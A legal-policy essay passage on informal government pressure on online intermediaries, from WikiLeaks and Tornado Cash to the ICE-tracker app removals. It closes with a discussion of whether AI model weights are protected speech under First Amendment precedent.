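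WikiLeaks then lost its web address. EveryDNS (2010), the company that directed visitors from wikileaks.org to the right server, gave 24 hours' notice on the evening of December 1. It said the attacks on WikiLeaks threatened almost 500,000 other websites on its network. This commercial reason is believable, although the notice came only hours after Lieberman's appeal.

### PayPal and the State Department letter

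PayPal, which handled donations to WikiLeaks, suspended the site's account on December 4. A few days later Osama Bedier, a PayPal vice-president, told a conference that the State Department had sent a letter on November 27 about the illegality of the site's activities. He seemed to be admitting that the government had told PayPal what to do. PayPal then clarified that the letter had gone to WikiLeaks, according to the BBC's *PayPal says it stopped Wikileaks payments on US letter*, and a State Department official denied having contacted the company. A PayPal spokesman told reporters that no government agency had been in touch, The Next Web reported. PayPal later said it had reviewed the account after the department publicised its letter, according to Governance Now.

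These accounts are consistent if PayPal learned of the letter from the news and drew its own conclusion. Harold Koh, the US State Department's legal adviser in 2010, had addressed the letter to WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange and his lawyer. Koh wrote that anyone who supplied the documents without authorisation had broken US law, and that while WikiLeaks held them, "the violation of the law is ongoing". He demanded that WikiLeaks stop publishing the documents, return them and destroy its copies.

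Benkler reads the letter as carefully drafted so that Koh could insinuate that WikiLeaks was breaking the law without asserting it, because the offence Koh described was the leak to WikiLeaks, not the publication. The sentence about an ongoing violation seems closer to an accusation than Benkler allows, and a payment company's compliance staff could easily have read it as one. Still, Koh cited no statute, and no court had ruled on the point.

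MasterCard and Visa stopped handling payments early the following week. Bank of America did the same about ten days later. It may have had its own reason, since WikiLeaks was rumoured to hold some of the bank's documents.

The government had a formal means of imposing the same cut-off, the Treasury's sanctions list of people and organisations with whom Americans may not do business. In January 2011 Representative Peter King asked the Treasury to add WikiLeaks and Assange to the list (House Committee on Homeland Security, *King Calls on Treasury Secretary Geithner to Act to Disrupt WikiLeaks*, 2011). According to CBS News' *U.S. Treasury*, the Treasury refused because it had no evidence that they met the criteria. It therefore could not justify ordering the cut-off that the payment companies had already made voluntarily.

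Benkler (2011) explains that the First Amendment limited what politicians could do to WikiLeaks but did not require private companies to serve it. Politicians could publicly imply that the site was acting illegally without having to prove it, and companies worried about their image could drop the site. Benkler doubts that the administration coordinated all of this. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, called the reaction to the leak "overwrought".

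WikiLeaks would have struggled to win a lawsuit over the government pressure. Unlike Sheriff Dart in the later Backpage case, Koh did not write to the card companies, and Lieberman named no penalty. Most of the companies also cited their own terms, so WikiLeaks would have faced the same problem of proof that defeated the plaintiffs in *Murthy*.

The loss of Amazon hardly affected access to the cables. DW's *WikiLeaks' online dance* (2010) reported that WikiLeaks was back within hours at a Swiss address, wikileaks.ch, after EveryDNS withdrew. WikiLeaks also asked supporters to host copies, known as mirrors, and had 208 within hours, according to iTnews' *Wikileaks attempts "mass mirror"*. eWeek reported that the list soon passed 1,000.

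Volunteers could copy WikiLeaks' files, but they could not build a substitute for Visa and MasterCard. In October 2011, WikiLeaks said the payment blockade had cut off 95% of its revenue, and it suspended publishing to raise funds. Civitai later faced the same dependence on payment companies when its processor objected to some of its content.

### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

In 2022 the Treasury did use its sanctions list, against a piece of software called Tornado Cash. Transfers on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, go into a public ledger called a blockchain, so anyone who links an account to a person can see that person's payments. Tornado Cash is a mixer, which hides the link between sender and recipient. *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024), an appeals court opinion by Judge Don Willett, explains how it works. A user pays, say, 100 units of Ethereum's currency into a shared pool and receives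 a secret key, which the user can later present to withdraw 100 units to a different account. An observer can easily match the deposit to the withdrawal if only one person is using the pool, but each additional user makes this harder.

Smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain, carry out these steps without human involvement. In 2020 Tornado Cash's developers permanently gave up the power to change or remove the pool contracts, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. People still controlled some other parts of the system.

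Mixers have lawful uses. One plaintiff in *Van Loon* wanted to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. But thieves also use mixers. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) states that more than $7 billion had been laundered through the service since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a hacking group sponsored by North Korea.

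On August 8, 2022, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) added Tornado Cash to the sanctions list. The entry covered the tornado.cash website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address. From then on, Americans could not provide funds, goods or services to Tornado Cash or receive any from it. The Treasury did not mention GitHub or the publication of source code in its announcement.

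GitHub took down the main repository anyway, along with the primary developers' accounts and the code they had contributed, according to EFF. Within a few days Dutch authorities arrested a Tornado Cash developer, and programmers began to worry that they could be prosecuted for contributing code.

Removing the source code did not affect the mixer, whose working copy ran on Ethereum, but it hurt people who wanted to read, teach or improve the code. In a court brief, EFF argued that the government did not need to reach the GitHub repository to deal with the illegal uses, which allegedly made up about a third of the total.

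### Why GitHub removed more than it had to

GitHub's difficulty started with an ambiguous name on the sanctions list. EFF noted that "Tornado Cash" could mean the open-source project, the program running on Ethereum, the website or a group of people, and the Treasury had not named any individuals. If it meant a group that included the developers, GitHub might be providing a forbidden service by hosting their accounts, but storing a text copy of the code was probably harmless if the name meant only the running program.

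GitHub also had to consider the consequences of being wrong. If it kept the code and the Treasury took the broad view, OFAC could impose a civil penalty even if the company didn't know it was violating sanctions. If it removed the code and the Treasury took the narrow view, it would lose one free project and annoy some programmers. Even a one in twenty chance of a $10 million penalty would have made the expected cost of keeping the code $500,000, far more than GitHub could hope to earn from a single repository.

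The same calculation favoured removing as much as possible. GitHub could have closed the developers' accounts but left the existing code readable, or blocked only new contributions. Either option would have required its lawyers to decide what the Treasury had meant, and GitHub would have borne the risk if they were wrong. Taking down everything avoided the question. Lawyers call it overcompliance when a company gives up lawful activity to stay well clear of an uncertain legal limit.

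This account is inferred from incentives, but EFF (2023) reached a similar conclusion. It blamed the listing's vagueness for making a company as "large and well-lawyered" as Microsoft, GitHub's owner, believe it had to take the code down entirely.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, used Tornado Cash's code to teach students about privacy technology. After the takedown, he uploaded a copy to his own GitHub account. EFF represented him and wrote to OFAC, arguing that the First Amendment protected both his right to publish the code and GitHub's right to host it, since US courts have treated source code as speech. Few people who upload a file have Green's expertise to explain why it is useful, or lawyers willing to defend it.

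OFAC did not give EFF a substantive reply, but on September 13, five weeks after the listing, it published new guidance. Under it, Americans could copy the code, put it online for others to view, discuss it, teach it and print it in textbooks, "absent additional facts". EFF welcomed the guidance but pointed out that it did not cover developing the code further or reusing it in other projects. EFF also found the phrase "additional facts" too vague to help a programmer who wanted to do anything beyond the listed examples.

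GitHub restored the repositories later that month, but only in read-only mode, according to The Block's *GitHub restores Tornado Cash's code in 'read-only' mode*. People could read the code, but the project could not resume development there. ForkLog's *GitHub partially unblocked Tornado Cash code repositories* reported that GitHub had also partially unblocked the contributors. The remaining restrictions closely matched the Treasury's guidance, since GitHub allowed what the guidance expressly permitted and held back on what it left unclear. This is fairly strong evidence that GitHub originally removed the code because it feared the sanctions, not because it independently objected to the software.

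The Treasury had a legitimate interest in the developers because parts of Tornado Cash could still change, and new code might have helped launderers. Suspending the accounts of people who maintained the system was therefore easier to justify than removing code that the Treasury later said anyone could publish. The Treasury could have avoided much of the trouble by including its September guidance in the August announcement.

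### The Van Loon ruling and the delisting

Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury with backing from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. They lost in the trial court but won in the Fifth Circuit on November 26, 2024, more than two years after GitHub's takedown.

The court had to decide whether the pool contracts were "property". The sanctions statute lets the president block property in which a foreign person or country has an interest, but doesn't define the term. Judge Willett consulted dictionaries from around 1977, when Congress passed the statute, and concluded that property must be capable of being owned. An owner needs at least some control over a thing, including the right to keep other people from using it. After the 2020 ceremony, nobody could alter the pool contracts or stop anyone from using them, so nobody could own them and OFAC could not block them.

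The Treasury argued that its own regulations defined property to include contracts and services "of any nature". Willett answered that everything on that list can be owned, and that the pool contracts were neither contracts nor services in the ordinary sense. He observed that the sanctions had not prevented the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money. He called the security concern "undeniably legitimate" and suggested that Congress might update the law.

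The ruling offers little protection to someone who hosts code or model weights. It concerned programs that no one controls, whereas a model's developer usually claims rights in the weights and sets licence terms. The users also argued that the sanctions violated the First Amendment, but they lost on that point in the trial court and did not appeal it. The Fifth Circuit therefore never considered whether the Treasury had infringed anyone's speech rights with a listing so unclear that GitHub removed lawful material.

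The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on March 21, 2025. It attributed the decision to its own discretion and to "novel legal and policy issues" (WorldECR, *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge*, 2025). It told the trial court that the case was now moot, meaning nothing was left to decide (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Notice*, 2025). CoinDesk (2025) suggested that the Treasury may have been trying to avoid a ruling that would have forced it to keep Tornado Cash off the list permanently. The judge nevertheless held in April 2025 that the designation was unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

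### Police units that refer content for removal

Lieberman's staff contacted Amazon about one website, but some European governments contact platforms about objectionable content every day. London's Metropolitan Police has had a Counter Terrorism Internet Referral Unit since 2010, and Europol, the European Union's police agency, started its own in July 2015. Officers look for terrorist propaganda and report it to platforms as a possible breach of their terms. The platform then decides whether to remove the material, and faces no penalty for declining this kind of request.

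Platforms rarely decline government requests to remove content. Europol reported that its referral unit flagged more than 11,000 messages on 31 platforms in its first year and that the platforms removed 91.4% of the content. In 2018 the British government credited its own referral unit with the removal of about 300,000 items since 2010.

A high removal rate might mean that the officers choose well, since much terrorist propaganda clearly breaks platforms' rules, or that platforms trust the police and don't look closely. The rate doesn't show which, because no court reviews a referral before the platform acts on it. In April 2019 the Internet Archive, a non-profit online library, said it had received more than 550 notices in one week that wrongly identified its pages as terrorist propaganda. The pages included scholarly articles, US government broadcasts and whole collections with millions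 of items. The notices came from a French police unit using Europol's system. The archive's staff checked them and objected publicly, but a host that removed nine in ten referred items without checking would have taken down hundreds of lawful pages.

Since June 2022, national authorities in the European Union have had a binding alternative to referrals. They can order a platform to remove terrorist content within one hour. The order must state reasons, and both the platform and the person who posted the material can challenge it in court, whereas a referral gives them no order to challenge.

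## The removal of immigration-enforcement trackers from Apple and Facebook

In October 2025 the US attorney general, Pamela Bondi, told the press that her department had demanded that Apple remove an app from its App Store, and that Apple had done it. When Amazon dropped WikiLeaks, by contrast, outsiders could only guess what a senator's staff had said to the company. Bondi's statement became central evidence in *Rosado v. Bondi*, in which a federal judge found in April 2026 that officials had probably coerced both Apple and Facebook. Plaintiffs rarely get this far. The law professor Eric Goldman had earlier counted six such suits in the federal appeals court for the western states, and the defendants had won all six.

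### The apps and the Facebook group

All the tools in dispute concerned Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. ICEBlock, an iPhone app by Joshua Aaron, let users report where they had seen ICE officers so that others could avoid them. Red Dot was a similar app.

Eyes Up, by contrast, was an archive of videos that might serve as evidence of civil rights violations. Mark Hodges, who runs a video production company in Indiana, built it, and he or another moderator watched each video before publishing it on a map. By then the officers would normally have left.

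Kassandra Rosado, who sells jewellery in the Chicago area, started the Facebook group "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland" in January 2025, when fear of raids was keeping customers away from the community events where she had a stall. The group stayed small until ICE began a surge of arrests in the city in September, and by October it had nearly 100,000 members. *Verified Complaint for Civil Rights Violations* (2026), a sworn account by Rosado and by Hodges's company, states that Facebook's moderators removed only five posts out of thousands, and that Facebook told Rosado these violations "don't hurt your group".

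Officials had been talking about prosecution since the summer. After CNN reported on ICEBlock on June 30, Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, said she was working with the Justice Department to see whether they could prosecute the network. Bondi said on Fox News that Aaron "better watch out".

### The removals of October 2025

Apple removed ICEBlock and Red Dot on October 2. Bondi told Fox that day, "We reached out to Apple today demanding they remove the ICEBlock app". Apple removed Eyes Up on October 3. It told both Aaron and Hodges that information from law enforcement showed their apps provided officers' locations, which people could use to harm the officers.

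Apple cited guideline 1.1.1, which prohibits "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content", a description that doesn't fit a video archive well. According to the complaint, Apple had removed only seven apps by US developers under this rule from 2022 to 2024. It had also reviewed Eyes Up in August 2025 and approved it without raising the rule.

About ten days later, on October 12, the political activist Laura Loomer used social media to draw Bondi's and Noem's attention to the Chicago Facebook group. The next day she wrote that a Justice Department source had told her the department had contacted Facebook about such pages. According to Rosado, Facebook disabled the group that day. On October 14 Bondi announced that Facebook had acted "following outreach from" her department, and Noem also credited the department. Facebook told Rosado that the group had broken its standards "multiple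 times". When journalists asked whether the Justice Department had requested the removal, a spokesperson declined to comment and pointed them to Bondi's post.

### Judge Alonso's ruling

Hodges's company and Rosado sued Bondi and Noem in Chicago on February 11, 2026. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, represented them. They did not sue the technology companies (Bloomberg Government, *Bondi, Noem Sued for ‘Coercing’ the Suppression of ICE Videos*, 2026). They asked Judge Jorge Alonso for a preliminary injunction, which required them to show that they would probably win, and on April 17 he agreed to grant one.

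He first had to decide whether the plaintiffs could trace the removals to the government, the point on which the social media users in *Murthy* had failed. Goldman, in *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives*, quotes the three facts that satisfied him:

- Facebook had already reviewed the group, and Apple had already reviewed Eyes Up, and both had found that the content met their requirements.
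- Both companies changed their position and removed the content immediately after officials contacted them.
- The officials publicly took credit for the removals.

The earlier reviews made it harder to argue, as in *Murthy*, that the companies had simply applied their own rules. Apple accepted Eyes Up in August, knowing what it was and how it worked. The officials' own statements then offered an explanation for why Apple had changed its mind by October.

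Bondi's best-known statement was about ICEBlock and did not mention Eyes Up, so Alonso had to infer that Apple removed both apps for the same reason. That inference is fair, because Apple gave both developers the same explanation.

On coercion, Alonso found that Bondi and Noem had "demanded, rather than requested" the removals. A demand, unlike a request, implies that the company can't refuse, especially when it comes from the person in charge of federal prosecutions. Bondi had used the word "demanding" about Apple, but she had called the contact with Facebook "outreach", so the evidence there was thinner. Alonso relied on Loomer's second-hand report that the department had told Facebook it needed to remove the pages, and on Noem's post saying that platforms "must be PROACTIVE" in stopping people from doxxing officers (publishing details that identify them).

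Alonso also pointed to hints that refusal might lead to prosecution. On October 8, after claiming credit for takedowns, Bondi said the government was "not going to stop at just arresting the violent criminals" on the streets. Noem's post about proactive platforms also promised to prosecute people who doxxed agents. Alonso accepted that these statements might not be direct threats against Apple or Facebook, but he called them "intimations of a threat." Citing *Bantam Books*, he held that thinly veiled threats were enough to make the plaintiffs likely to succeed.

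Bondi made her remark five days after Apple had removed Eyes Up, and Noem made hers after Facebook had disabled the group. Neither remark can have caused the removal that came before it, although each may help to explain why the companies put nothing back. The threats from the summer do much to explain the removals themselves. Officials had been prepared to talk about prosecuting a news channel for describing an app, so the company that distributed the app had good reason to worry.

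### The argument from officers' safety

Bondi's justification was that ICEBlock "is designed to put ICE agents at risk just for doing their jobs", according to The Blaze's *Obama judge rules Trump ban on ICE fighting apps unconstitutional*. A Department of Homeland Security spokeswoman said such apps were illegal and put officers in harm's way.

Immigration-enforcement trackers pose a real danger. Someone planning an attack could use a live map of officers' positions, and an app store could reasonably decide not to supply one. In September 2025 a shooting at an ICE office in Dallas killed two detainees. A year later Apple said that concerns about agents' safety after the shooting had prompted it to remove ICEBlock and similar apps, and that the administration had raised some of those concerns (Sellers, 2026, *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety*).

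This argument is strongest against ICEBlock, which existed to share officers' current locations. It has some force against Rosado's group, whose members posted fresh sightings, though mainly to help people avoid officers. It is weak against Eyes Up, which showed where officers had been. Hodges explained this when he appealed to Apple and offered to address any safety concerns, but Apple refused to reinstate the app.

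Officials also had lawful ways to act on the danger. They could have given Apple whatever evidence they had about the shooting and left the decision to the company, or prosecuted anyone who used an app to plan an attack. They could also have argued in court that the posts and videos fell outside the First Amendment, as incitement to imminent violence does. *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy* (Calvert, 2026) quotes Volokh's observation that the government made no such argument.

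Apple's explanation doesn't show how much government pressure affected its decision. AppleInsider's *Safety concerns forced ICEblock removal, Apple tells lawmaker* (2026) commented that the company was never going to admit to giving in. Apple may well have been worried about both the risk of an attack and pressure from the attorney general.

### What the injunction could and couldn't do

The two sides could not agree on the order's wording, so Alonso followed the language that the appeals court in Chicago had used against the sheriff in *Backpage*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), dated May 5, bars the officials and anyone acting for them from pressing Facebook, officially or behind the scenes, to take down Rosado's group or "continue to suppress" it. They also may not threaten Facebook with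 sanctions for reinstating the group. The same terms apply to Apple and Eyes Up. The government had seven days to send the order to Apple and to Meta, Facebook's owner, and to everyone at the two companies whom officials had contacted about the removals.

The words "continue to suppress" address the lasting effect of a threat. A company that took an app down out of fear may keep it down for the same reason, even after the official has stopped making threats. The notice informed the companies' staff that the government could not punish them for reversing the removals.

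The order covers only one group and one app, and leaves out ICEBlock and Red Dot. It requires nothing of Apple or Facebook, which can keep the content down under their own rules. Goldman calls restoring it their editorial prerogative. He argues that the government had already won because it had sidelined two tools for many months, possibly for good.

He has a point about the delay, since the order came seven months after the removals. But he goes too far in treating the tools as sidelined, because people could still get Eyes Up from its website and from Google Play. Rosado opened a second Facebook group on the day she lost the first, and by February it had about 50,000 members, half as many as the first. She had also become more cautious. Moderators vetted each new member and allowed only posts about sightings, so members could no longer post opinions about ICE's tactics.

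The government asked Alonso to dismiss the case in June, and he refused on August 4. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi* listed no appeal as of late October. On November 12 the government agreed to make the injunction permanent, according to FIRE's *VICTORY*. The deadline for collecting evidence was eight days away, and the settlement spared the government a trial at which its messages to Apple and Facebook might have become public.

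Bondi and Noem had both lost their posts by May, and the plaintiffs had not sought damages from either. In mid-November, Focal News' *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026) still listed the website and Google Play as the places to find Eyes Up. By then the order had lifted any threat to Apple that it could, which suggests that Apple either agreed with the removal or saw little to gain from reversing it.

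### The separate ICEBlock suit

Aaron has made less progress, although he sued first, in Washington on December 8, 2025, and Bondi's "demanding" statement was about his own app. The government argues that he can't separate officials' criticism from Apple's independent reasons for removing ICEBlock, and that nobody said anything a reasonable person would take as a threat. It also objects that he offers only "conclusory allegations" about what Bondi's department told Apple, according to MediaPost's *Trump Admin Battles ICEBlock Creator Over App Store Ouster*.

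The objection has some merit, since an official who wants to look tough on television may describe a fairly polite email as a demand. Bondi's account was also imprecise elsewhere. She said the department had made Google take down "the ICEBlock apps", but ICEBlock was an iPhone app, so she presumably meant similar ones. But the government is asking a court to discount its own attorney general's description of what she did, while it and Apple hold the messages that would settle the matter.

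Aaron also alleges that officials threatened him. He says that after they warned him he was under investigation, he gave up plans for an Android version, changed his travel schedule and switched to encrypted communications. Both sides finished their written arguments on the government's motion to dismiss by April 24. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*, the docket showed no ruling by mid-November. Apple's statement about the Dallas shooting could help either side, because it supports the government's claim that Apple had its own reasons but also confirms that the administration's concerns were among them.

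### If an official asks quietly about a model

Goldman wonders why officials gave the court such a clear example. He suggests they may have been incompetent, wanted President Trump to notice their work, or expected no consequences. He also asks whether the result would have been different if Bondi and Noem had merely posted a thank-you to the companies for helping ICE. It might well have been, because a thank-you would still have linked the government to the removals but given the plaintiffs far less evidence of a demand or a threat.

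Now suppose that an official phones a model hub and asks it to look at a model, uploaded the week before, whose safeguards have been removed. The official never mentions the call in public. The hub deletes the file and cites its own rules. The uploader doesn't know about the call, so can't show that the hub acted right after it.

The uploader would probably have no earlier approval to cite either. Apple reviews apps before listing them, but a hub with three million models can't have examined most of them closely, so the official's call may be the first time anyone there has thought about the file. A rule against malicious models would also fit such a file much better than Apple's rule against mean-spirited content fitted Eyes Up.

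Rosado could produce a message from Facebook saying that her group was in no trouble. Few people who upload a model will have similar evidence. The maker of a well-known model would be better placed, especially if the hub had promoted the model or had kept it up after reviewing an earlier complaint.

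## Whether model weights count as protected speech

An uploader who can prove that an official's threat caused a takedown must also show, under the test from the NRA's case against Vullo, that the threat was meant to punish or suppress the uploader's speech. Paperbacks, classified ads and videos of arrests are plainly speech, but a 56-gigabyte file of numbers may not be. If model weights aren't speech, an official could threaten a model hub as openly as Sheriff Dart threatened the card companies, and the uploader would have no First Amendment claim.

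Officials would still need legal authority to issue a binding order. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that agencies could not require approval for model releases without new legislation from Congress. This limit does little to protect someone whose file is removed by a platform after an official's phone call, because the official has not issued an order.

### The encryption and DVD cases

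Courts first faced a similar question about ordinary software. Programmers write source code in a language that people can read, such as Python, and another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle in the 1990s. Export rules required a licence to publish it, and the State Department refused him one for both the source code and his academic paper about it. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him. The judges relied on evidence that cryptographers use source code to state hypotheses precisely, test them and review one another's results, much as economists use graphs. The government objected that the code could also be turned into working encryption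 software, but the court held that the code was still speech.

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Bernstein* has no legal force. The court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, and the State Department settled before they could rule (Rozenshtein 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). The decision still gave Silicon Valley the slogan "code is speech". EFF, which represented Bernstein, now argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same concerns as the old limits on encryption.

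Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. Unlike the Ninth Circuit, it did not consider how people used the code.

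*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had posted its source code and object code online. The Second Circuit held that either kind of code can be speech when one programmer uses it to inform another, though a command to a computer is never speech. The court still upheld a ban on distributing the program because the law targeted what the program did to a DVD, not anything Corley wanted to say.

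### How strong the government's reasons must be

Corley's defeat shows that the government can sometimes restrict something even after a court recognizes it as speech. The court then decides how strong the government's reasons must be, which lawyers call the level of scrutiny.

| Level | When it usually applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law targets speech because of its content | A compelling reason, and a restriction tailored narrowly to it |
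| Intermediate scrutiny | The law targets something else but restricts speech along the way | An important reason unrelated to suppressing ideas, and a restriction no greater than necessary |
| Rational basis | The law does not restrict speech | A legitimate aim and a sensible connection to it |

If a state banned the distribution of models with their safeguards removed, strict scrutiny would require it to explain why a milder measure, such as gating the files or prosecuting people who misuse them, would not work. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state could argue that the ban targeted the malware such models help to write rather than anyone's opinions, and it would have a fair chance of winning, as the government did in Corley. If publishing weights is not speech at all, the state would almost certainly win.

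Courts designed these levels of scrutiny for laws, which have a text and a stated purpose. Mark and Scher think that a licensing scheme for model releases could survive even if weights are speech, because it would give developers a procedure for contesting a refusal. A threat made over the phone provides no such procedure. The Supreme Court objected to the Rhode Island commission in *Bantam Books* in large part because it lacked procedural safeguards.

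### Files for 3D-printed guns

The most important recent case began in July 2018, when New Jersey's attorney general sent a letter to Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. The company had already fought the federal government over the files and reached a settlement, as Richmond Journal of Law & Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts. The attorney general told the company to "cease and desist" from publishing the files for use by New Jersey residents, and threatened legal action if it had not stopped by August 1. The files were off its website by July 31.

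New Jersey then had no law specifically about such files, so the letter relied on the state's general nuisance and negligence laws. In November the legislature made it a crime to distribute the files to residents without a gun manufacturer's licence. Defense Distributed challenged both the letter and the statute. The parties argued for years over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey. On February 12, 2026, Defense Distributed lost in the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware.

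Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for a unanimous panel. She accepted that code can be speech but refused to presume that it is. Someone who wants First Amendment protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas, and "purely functional code" gets no protection. Her test has five parts:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
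- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom
- whether its purpose is to do something, to express something or both
- what, if anything, it communicates

Krause rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison with sheet music. She reasoned that playing music is always expressive, whereas code can make a machine do something that expresses nothing. She borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who had pointed out that the most instructive way to teach someone how to rob a bank is to rob one. She thought code was more like aeronautical charts, which an earlier court had treated as a product, like a compass, rather than as a book.

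She did not decide whether the gun files are speech. Defense Distributed's complaint listed file formats and asserted that every file had technical, artistic and political value, but it didn't explain what the files contained or how people used them. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add those details, and it had declined. The company therefore lost its challenge to an explicit threat, without a ruling on whether the threat was lawful, because it had not shown that the threat was aimed at speech. An uploader who sued over pressure on a model hub could lose in the same way.

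Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues that what code does should affect how far the government may regulate it, not whether the First Amendment applies. The petition adds that plaintiffs will now need something close to expert testimony before they can collect any evidence. That worry is reasonable. Two weeks after the ruling, a federal judge in Florida adopted its test in *CTRLPew v. Chiu* and denied temporary relief because the complaint alleged too few facts. But Defense Distributed is a poor example of the burden because it turned down the chance to meet it. A researcher could explain in a few pages what a model is for and who studies it.

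New Jersey at first chose not to respond to the petition. The Supreme Court asked for a response on September 24, which suggests that at least one justice was interested, and the state filed its opposition on November 25. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) showed no decision as of December 2.

### The argument that weights are not speech

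Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks that publishing weights is clearly not speech. He argues that people use source code to explain ideas to each other, but use weights to make a computer produce an output. To show the difference, he prints the source code of a toy model beside its weights. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the code, but even an expert can't tell what the weights mean without running the model or analysing it with other software.

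Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) argue in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that nobody writes model weights, because a training process sets them automatically. This makes weights look even less like speech than object code, which is compiled from source code that a programmer wrote. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) draws the same contrast for copyright but leaves the First Amendment question open.

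Mark and Scher also compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit denied protection in *Bernstein*. As Krause points out, however, the court expressed no opinion on object code because it had no evidence of how people used it to express anything. The Second Circuit later treated object code as speech in some circumstances. The precedents therefore support the argument against protecting weights less than its proponents suggest, and it has to rest mainly on what weights are and what people do with them.

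### Four replies

The lawyer Michel Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, responds to the objection that people can't read model weights. He points out that nobody can read the pits on a CD-ROM or the raw data of a digital photograph either, yet both carry speech once software decodes them. He is right that unreadability can't settle the matter. But a photograph file always decodes to the same photograph, which somebody chose to take, whereas a language model can produce an argument for a tax cut in one conversation and against it in the next. Paradis accepts that a model usually conveys no particular idea, but replies that expression doesn't need to convey one to be protected, since the law also protects instrumental music.

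Paradis's second argument is that the people who train a model shape its behavior by choosing and weighting the training data. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts, for example, would behave very differently from one trained on MSNBC. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, develops a similar argument from Anthropic's practice of writing down the values it wants its Claude models to have and training them accordingly. This argument works well for developers who can document their choices, but less well for someone who downloads a finished model and runs a standard program to strip out its refusals. Paradis also limits his claim to language models. He would treat a model of protein folding like any other scientific data, which matters because a security agency may well worry most about models for biology.

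Researchers have a different claim, because they study and alter weights and publish the results, and others often can't check a finding without the same file. Rozenshtein reports that in 2024 a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned the Commerce Department that export controls on weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". He responds with another of Kerr's examples: the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand it over and let someone take it apart, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. The same is true of a sample of a new virus mailed to a colleague. The research argument therefore probably can't protect weights in general, but it could protect a particular upload, such as an altered model that a laboratory publishes with a paper to show how easily its safeguards can be removed. Krause's test allows for this because it depends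 partly on who is communicating and why.

The best reply rests on the rights of people who use models. The government could not ban the sale of a video game on the ground that the disc holds only object code, because the ban would keep players from the game. Rozenshtein raises this example and concedes that a restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model. He thinks this will seldom matter, since most people use closed models or reach models through the cloud. He seems to dismiss the problem too easily. A government can't usually defend a ban on one book by pointing out that shops sell others, and some users need the file itself because they want to keep their conversations off other companies' computers. A court should consider the alternatives when it weighs how much harm a restriction does, but they don't show that the restriction is harmless.

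*Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) suggests that users' rights may make it unnecessary to decide whether a model's creators have any. Even Salib (2024), who argues that AI output is nobody's protected speech, accepts that the First Amendment applies, less stringently, to rules on tools that help people speak. So a court that rejected the claim that weights are speech might still apply something like intermediate scrutiny to a ban on publishing them. This would be an awkward basis for a lawsuit by victims of informal pressure, because the right would belong to users, and in *Murthy* the Supreme Court denied standing to plaintiffs who relied on a general right to hear what others would have posted.

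### A hub's right to choose what it carries

A model hub may have First Amendment rights separate from those of its uploaders. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media platforms moderate posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, with guidance from the majority that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's speech according to its own standards, even if it uses algorithms to do it.

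Hugging Face could argue that its rules and its choice of models to promote are decisions of this kind. The argument would be weaker for most of its three million models, which nobody there has examined closely. The majority in *Moody* also did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and a list of trending models may be such a feed. *Moody* concerns compilations of speech, so Hugging Face's claim also depends partly on whether the models count as speech. Its claim is stronger for the text on its pages, including the descriptions and source code that uploaders publish with their weights. An official who asked it to remove a whole page would also be asking it to suppress that text.

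The Supreme Court protected a different kind of intermediary in *Smith v. California* (1959) by overturning the conviction of a Los Angeles bookseller who stocked an obscene book. As Barthold (2026) explains in *AI + 1A*, if booksellers were liable for the contents of every book, they would stock only those they had inspected, and the public would lose lawful books as well. The same would be true of a hub that had to inspect every model, although it could still be required to remove a file it knew was illegal.

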